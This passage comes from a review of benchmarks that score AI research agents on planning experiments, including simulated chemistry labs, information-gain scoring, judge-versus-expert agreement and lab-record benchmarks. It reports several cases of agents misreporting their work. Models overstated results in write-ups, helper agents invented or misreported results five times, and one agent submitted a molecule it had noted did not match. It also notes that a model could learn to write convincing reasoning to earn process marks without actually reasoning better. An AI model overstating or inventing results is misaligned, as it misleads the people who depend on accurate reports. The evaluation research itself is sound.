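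The two rejections are fairly convincing despite the biases, because the reviewers gave specific reasons and the scores were far from the borderline. Kirgis and colleagues also reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw many of the same faults. But two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of work, and a broader study would need days of an expert's time for each review.

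Epoch AI, a research group, has applied staff standards to a wider range of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. In a follow-up a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the newest two, met the standard expected of an employee. These models are more recent than those in SCOPE or TIDE-Bench, but the averages cover several kinds of work, so they are only indirect evidence about planning.

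### Checking the write-up against the result

Some open-ended research can be scored by measuring its result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The evaluators compared the improvement that each technique produced, so they did not need to judge whether a model's idea resembled the published one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

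The models overstated these results in their write-ups, so a judge that read only the write-ups would probably have scored them too highly. A rubric that rewards confident conclusions would make this worse. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no misrepresented results in the final papers, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when experiments failed to support them. However, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught the errors only because its instructions told it to check their work.

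An evaluator who has the logs can check each claim in a write-up against the run that produced it, which takes much less expertise than judging the experiment's design. A plan that nobody has run has no results to check. Most evaluators can't afford to run every plan, which is one attraction of simulated laboratories, where a program can return the result of a proposed experiment at little cost.

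## Scoring experimental planning in simulated laboratories

In a simulated laboratory, the evaluator sets the true answer, hides it from the model and provides a program that returns the result of each experiment the model proposes. The evaluator can then check the model's findings against the true answer without asking a judge whether the plan looked sensible. The program also records every experiment, so the evaluator can score each choice and compare it with the model's written reasoning.

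### Twenty possible reactions

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a simulated laboratory around a common problem in chemistry, finding the series of steps (the mechanism) by which a catalyst turns a starting material (the substrate) into a product. The model receives a list of 20 candidate mechanisms. In some, the catalyst first has to change into an active form. In others, two catalyst molecules join together, and in many the catalyst gradually stops working. Each mechanism has ten sets of reaction rates, which makes 200 reaction systems.

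The model has five rounds to investigate each system, and each round has the same steps:

1. The model chooses the starting concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product.
2. The simulator runs the reaction and measures substrate and product at six moments, with some random error.
3. A fitting program adjusts the rates of all 20 mechanisms to match the data so far and returns a misfit value for each one. The value is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better.

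The model sees the 20 misfit values but never the measurements. A system counts as solved if the true mechanism has the lowest misfit after the fifth round. The model does not have to name the mechanism, so its accuracy depends only on the experiments it chose. This suits a test of planning, but it does not show whether the model would have drawn the right conclusion.

Some systems are probably hard for any planner because one candidate mechanism has every step of another plus an extra way for the catalyst to fail. The scoring does not penalize extra steps, so the longer mechanism can fit data generated by the shorter one almost as well as the true mechanism does, or slightly better by chance.

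### How much an experiment can reveal

A good experiment makes the model less uncertain about the mechanism. Kuroki and colleagues turn the misfit values into probabilities, so that a mechanism whose misfit is 3 lower than another's gets about 20 times its probability. The uncertainty is then the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₂₀ log₂ p₂₀)

Entropy is 0 when one mechanism has all the probability and about 4.3 bits when all 20 are equally likely. An experiment's information gain is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

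Nobody knows the gain before running the experiment, so a planner has to use the expected gain, which averages over the possible results. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces this measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley. Suppose that four mechanisms remain, all equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. If all four predict the same curve for an experiment, its expected gain is 0. An experiment that separates one mechanism from the other three has an expected gain of 0.81 bits, and one that splits the four into two pairs has an expected gain of 1 bit. The best choice is therefore often an experiment that splits the remaining mechanisms evenly, even if it cannot confirm the most likely one.

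Expected information gain is usually a fairer score for a single choice than the gain actually obtained, because a good experiment can have an unlucky result. Suppose a model gives one mechanism a probability of 90% and another 10%, and a well-chosen experiment moves both to 50%. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the information gain is negative, even though the result showed that the model was too confident. Entropy also measures only how strongly the data favour one mechanism, not whether that mechanism is true.

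*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain to score experiments in ten simulated settings, such as the spread of a disease and the growth of dugongs. It scores the findings separately, by having the model write an explanation of what it learned and a second model, which has seen none of the experiments, use that explanation to make predictions.

The measure has two weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues point out that it assumes the experimenter's model of the possible outcomes is correct, which is true in a simulator but often false in a real laboratory. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that choosing the largest gain at each step can also be short-sighted, because some experiments reveal little themselves but make later ones more useful. Calibrating an instrument is an example.

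### Models against simple strategies

Kuroki and colleagues compared the models with three automatic ways of choosing experiments:

- **Space-filling.** Before seeing any data, a program picks five experiments spread as widely as possible over the allowed concentrations. It solved 46.5% of the systems.
- **Bayesian optimisation.** After two space-filling experiments, a program learns which concentrations tend to lead to low entropy and chooses the next ones accordingly. It knows nothing about the mechanisms. It solved 42.5%.
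- **Expected information gain.** After each round, a program simulates 100 possible experiments under all 20 fitted mechanisms and picks the one with the largest expected gain. It scored higher than any model or other strategy.

The third strategy can run simulations, which the models cannot, and Kuroki and colleagues treat it as a reference point, not a competing method. It is not an upper limit on performance, because it uses a single best estimate of each mechanism's rates and ignores the uncertainty in them.

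Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 61.0% of the systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.0%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both solved 47.0%, about the same as the space-filling strategy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 scored close to Bayesian optimisation, and Qwen3-32B was lowest at 39.5%. With 200 systems, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so Claude Opus 4.7's lead over the space-filling strategy could be due to chance. Bayesian optimisation is also a weak baseline here, because it has only three rounds to use what it has learned.

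Gemini 3.1 Pro's experiments provide some evidence that it was not following a crude rule. About 26% of them combined an extreme amount of substrate with an extreme amount of catalyst, compared with 25% for the information-gain strategy and about 9% expected from choosing at random on the same logarithmic scale. The similar percentages for Gemini and the information-gain strategy do not show that they chose the same experiments for the same reasons.

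### Scoring the reasoning in four steps

Kuroki and colleagues also scored what the models wrote before each experiment. They divided the reasoning into four steps and marked each one 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (full).

| Step | What earns full marks | Result for the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Belief update | The listed candidates match those that the misfit values favour | High for every model |
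| Hypothesis discrimination | The text names the specific reaction step or catalyst state in which the candidates differ | High, but lower for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick |
| Experiment design | The proposed experiment directly tests that difference | Varied widely |
| Prediction | The text states what each candidate would produce, such as an early slowdown | Varied widely |

Given the same kind of system, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 both narrowed the possibilities to the same four mechanisms, but Gemini got full marks for design and prediction, while Mistral got partial marks, 1 for each. One of the mechanisms needs a second substrate molecule to join the catalyst, so Gemini proposed using very little substrate and predicted that the reaction would stall under that mechanism but continue under two of the others. Mistral proposed adding some product to see whether the system would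 "reset", but didn't state what the curve would look like under each mechanism.

Even Gemini's experiment would have left a chemist with two candidate mechanisms if the result had matched Gemini's prediction. The experiment targeted the mechanism with the second substrate molecule, but the true mechanism was one of the two that Gemini expected to behave alike.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged 1,200 responses, 120 from each of ten models, excluding each judge's marks for its own responses. Kuroki and colleagues compared the models' average marks with their accuracy using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.92 for experiment design and 0.74 for prediction. Ten models is a small sample, and a generally stronger model could be better at both writing and choosing experiments, so these correlations do not show that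 better written reasoning caused better accuracy.

### How well the judges agreed with chemists

Two researchers with chemistry expertise from the team's laboratory independently marked 60 of the responses for design and prediction, without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had scored them. These are the rank correlations:

| Step | Compared by | Expert 1 and judges | Expert 2 and judges | The two experts |
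|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Model averages | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Prediction | Single responses | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Experiment design | Model averages | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Experiment design | Single responses | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other on prediction, but the results for experiment design are mixed. The judges' agreement of 0.58 with the first expert has a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.88, so it is compatible with no agreement. On single responses, the experts agreed with each other more closely than the judges agreed with either of them. Each model average comes from only six responses.

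The sample contained no response that both judges scored 0 for design, so it could not test whether they recognise a useless experiment. This gap matters because the design score correlated more strongly with accuracy but has weaker support from the experts. The judges also do not see how informative the experiment turned out to be, so they can give full marks to a persuasive explanation of a poor choice.

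### Better predictions without better results

Kuroki and colleagues changed the prompt to test whether better reasoning scores lead to better results. They replaced a general request for plausible hypotheses and informative experiments with instructions to carry out the four steps explicitly. They tested the new prompt on nine of the models, since Mistral Large 3 was no longer available through the same service.

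The average prediction score rose for all nine models. The design scores changed less, and not all in the same direction. The table shows how many systems the models solved under each prompt. The change counts only systems with valid results under both prompts, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the two percentages.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Four-step prompt (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
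|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0 | 57.0 | −4.0 (−12.0 to 3.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5 | 54.5 | −3.0 (−11.5 to 5.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0 | 46.5 | −5.5 (−13.5 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0 | 46.5 | −0.5 (−9.5 to 8.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0 | 51.3 | +4.5 (−4.0 to 13.6) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5 | 39.5 | −4.0 (−12.0 to 4.0) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5 | 37.6 | −4.1 (−13.2 to 4.6) |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.0 | −4.0 (−11.5 to 3.5) |
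| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 41.0 | +1.5 (−6.5 to 9.5) |

Accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points, and every interval includes zero. These figures do not support the claim that the new prompt made all nine models better planners, although a developer who looked only at the prediction score would have concluded that it did.

The intervals are wide, so the test does not show that the two prompts are equally good. DeepSeek V3.2 could have gained as much as 13 points or lost as much as 4. Taken together, the nine results make a large general improvement unlikely, because accuracy fell for seven models and the average change was about −2 points.

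The new prompt's wording probably explains much of the rise in the prediction score. The rubric gives full marks for observable consequences "such as curvature, early slowdown, or final conversion", and the new prompt asks for all three by name. It may have shown the models what to write without improving their planning. The experts marked only responses to the original prompt, so nobody has checked whether the judges' marks are equally reliable for responses to the new one.

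Because the prompt asks the model to propose an experiment before predicting its outcome under each mechanism, a careful prediction can improve the choice of experiment only if the model goes back and changes it. The fitting program also interprets the data without using the prediction.

In another test, Kuroki and colleagues hid the definitions of the mechanisms, leaving the models only the labels M1 to M20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could apparently choose good experiments using the misfit values and its general knowledge of reactions. Its detailed arguments about catalyst steps may therefore have contributed little to its success, even though they earned high marks.

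Process scores are still useful. Under the four-step prompt, the design score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, while the prediction score's correlation was 0.59 and its true value could plausibly be zero. The scores helped to identify which models plan badly and where a developer might look for the cause. But a developer who changes a system to raise a process score has to measure the outcome again, because the score may no longer predict it. An evaluator could also calculate the expected information gain of each chosen experiment, which a model cannot raise just by writing a better explanation.

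### Agents that ignore their own evidence

A much larger and broader study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined agents' reasoning in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents handled well-defined procedures reliably when they had guidance. They did worse when they had to form and test hypotheses, and even the best system scored below 60% in the hardest versions of two such tasks. In those two areas, pass^k, the chance that every attempt succeeds, was below 0.05 after four to six attempts.

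To study the reasoning, the team labelled the hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence and judgements in 626 trajectories and drew links between them. They then searched for patterns, such as a piece of evidence with no link to any later judgement. These are some of the results:

| Pattern | Share of trajectories (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent gathers evidence and does not use it | 68 |
| Agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53 |
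| Agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26 |
| Agent tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7 |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It obtained a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one, but ignored the list and guessed structures one by one. In another run, it compared a proposed molecule with the measured spectrum, wrote that the molecule did not match, and submitted it anyway.

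Such cases are convincing, but the percentages are easy to misread. The 68% is the share of trajectories in which the pattern occurs at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent fails to use just 5% of its results, a run with 20 results has a 64% chance of containing at least one unused result. Longer runs will therefore look worse even when agents ignore evidence at the same rate. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, left evidence unused in 81% of its trajectories, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who chose a model by this measure alone would probably choose the wrong one.

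The 26% figure has a similar problem because it is a share of all trajectories, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and the agent had nothing to revise. A better figure would be a share of only the trajectories in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, also did the labelling. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of them. But they seem to have checked only the labels and links the model produced, which would not reveal the links it missed. Evidence counts as unused when it lacks a link, and the model's instructions were to leave out any link it was unsure of. The true rate of unused evidence could therefore be well below 68%.

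Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. A model may use a result without mentioning it, or write a justification after it has effectively settled on an answer. The labels describe what the agents wrote, which helps anyone checking the work, but they are weaker evidence of what determined the answer.

The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are older than today's leading ones, and each ran in two simple scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the models are at fault and that developers should train them to reason better. That may be right, but the chemistry test is a reason for caution. A model trained to earn marks for testing hypotheses and revising beliefs might learn only to write about doing so.

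### When the simulator is wrong

The chemistry models always had the true mechanism on their list. Real researchers often do not, and an explanation that fits the data well can then give them false confidence. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine models on this problem. Each model has to measure three thermal properties of a material by heating a sample. It receives the data from one experiment, designs up to four more and can use a simulator of heat flow. In some tasks the simulator leaves out something that affects the real sample, such as a glued joint inside it. The "real" sample is itself a more detailed simulation, so its true properties are known exactly.

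For each property the model reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The score, on a logarithmic scale, is

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

Lower scores are better. If the true value is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A wide range that contains the true value, such as 0.35 to 1.40, scores 0.60, and a narrow range that misses it, such as 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66. A model does best by reporting the range it believes, and the score can be computed without an LLM judge.

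When the simulator lacked some of the physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value in 99% of cases and GPT-6 Astra's in 94%. The other seven models claimed to be 95% sure, but their ranges contained the true value in 20% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Weston and colleagues also had two LLM judges decide whether each model named the missing effect. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 35% of its runs and Astra in 66%.

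Scoring whether a model named the effect was a poor substitute for scoring its answer. Opus's ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time when it named the effect, while Astra's did so 82% of the time even when it failed to name it. Astra often designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, such as gentle heating. A rubric that gave marks for naming the effect would have credited some of Opus's wrong answers and marked down many of Astra's right ones.

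Asking models for wider ranges did not help, but describing a good strategy to them improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. The description barely changed the share of ranges that contained the truth, so the ranges that missed probably missed by less. Evaluators therefore have to test each prompt to find out whether it improves an outcome measure.

### Laboratories built from real records

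A purely simulated laboratory can only return results its rules allow. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) instead builds 52 tasks from the records of real laboratories in the physical sciences, life sciences and engineering. The model receives the notebooks and data a laboratory had at some point in its work, designs experiments within a budget and submits a report, which a judge compares with what the laboratory later found.

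A second language model acts as the laboratory. It looks up the recorded result of a requested experiment or, if nobody performed that experiment, runs a program fitted to the laboratory's own data. When Wan and Zhu replayed requests that the real laboratories had made, their system's results deviated from the records in 2% of cases, compared with 41% for a language model given only the task description. It is less certain how realistic the results are for experiments far from anything on record, though most conclusions stayed the same when the team changed the assumptions behind such results in six tasks.

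The rubric has conclusion items, which check whether the report gives the correct answer, and verification items, which check whether the model reached that answer from evidence it obtained in the run. Wan and Zhu often split a key finding into one item of each kind. For example, if a laboratory's readings are too low because a pipette delivers too little liquid, one item could give credit for naming the pipette as the cause and another for testing it.

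Each task also marks a few core items, and a run scores 0 if any of them gets less than full credit. When the judge gives full credit for a core item, two further checks must agree. A model that guesses the right cause without testing it can score 0 if verification is a core item. This rule suits a laboratory, where an untested guess could lead to months of misdirected work, though it would be harsh for a simple factual question.

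These are the results for five of the 13 models, all at a high reasoning setting:

| Model | Average score (of 100) | Cost of all 52 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.0 | $424 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.2 | $141 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.7 | $46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.7 | $309 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.7 | $60 |

The expert routes taken from the records averaged 97.8 across the tasks. A run usually scores above 90 unless it fails completely, so the averages are close to pass rates, and Fable 5.2 probably passed about 24 of the 52 tasks. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is only two or three tasks, and each model had one run per task. When Wan and Zhu ran another model, DeepSeek-flash, three times, its average ranged from 15.9 to 21.9, so the order of the top two could easily change if the runs were repeated.

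The rule also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. Wan and Zhu had the judge mark 20 of Opus 5.5's runs three times each, and one run scored 0 in some of the judgements but not in others. A different judge agreed with the first on whether a run had passed in 19 of 20 cases. Wan and Zhu did not compare the judge's marks with those of human scientists, which would be a stronger test.

The scores seem to depend on the experiments. When Wan and Zhu set the budget to zero on 33 tasks, neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any. The models could not pass using only memory and the notes they received.

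Wan and Zhu also had Opus 5.5 write a plan before each run, and compared the plan with the run. Decisions that the plan stated in full earned 87% of their marks in the run, but those it never mentioned still earned 62%. The model evidently worked out many of them as results came in, so a grader who read only the plan would have underrated it. The same grader would have overrated it in 11 cases where Opus stated the right decision in full and still lost marks. In nine of these it carried out the experiment as planned, then misread the results or reported them badly.

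Wan and Zhu reran the eight failures in which Opus had used at least 90% of its experiment budget, this time with double the budget, and only two of the new runs passed. Of the 16 failures they classified on tasks that needed experiments, seven came from accepting an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In one, a test for sugar in oyster tissue gave readings about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but it never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount.
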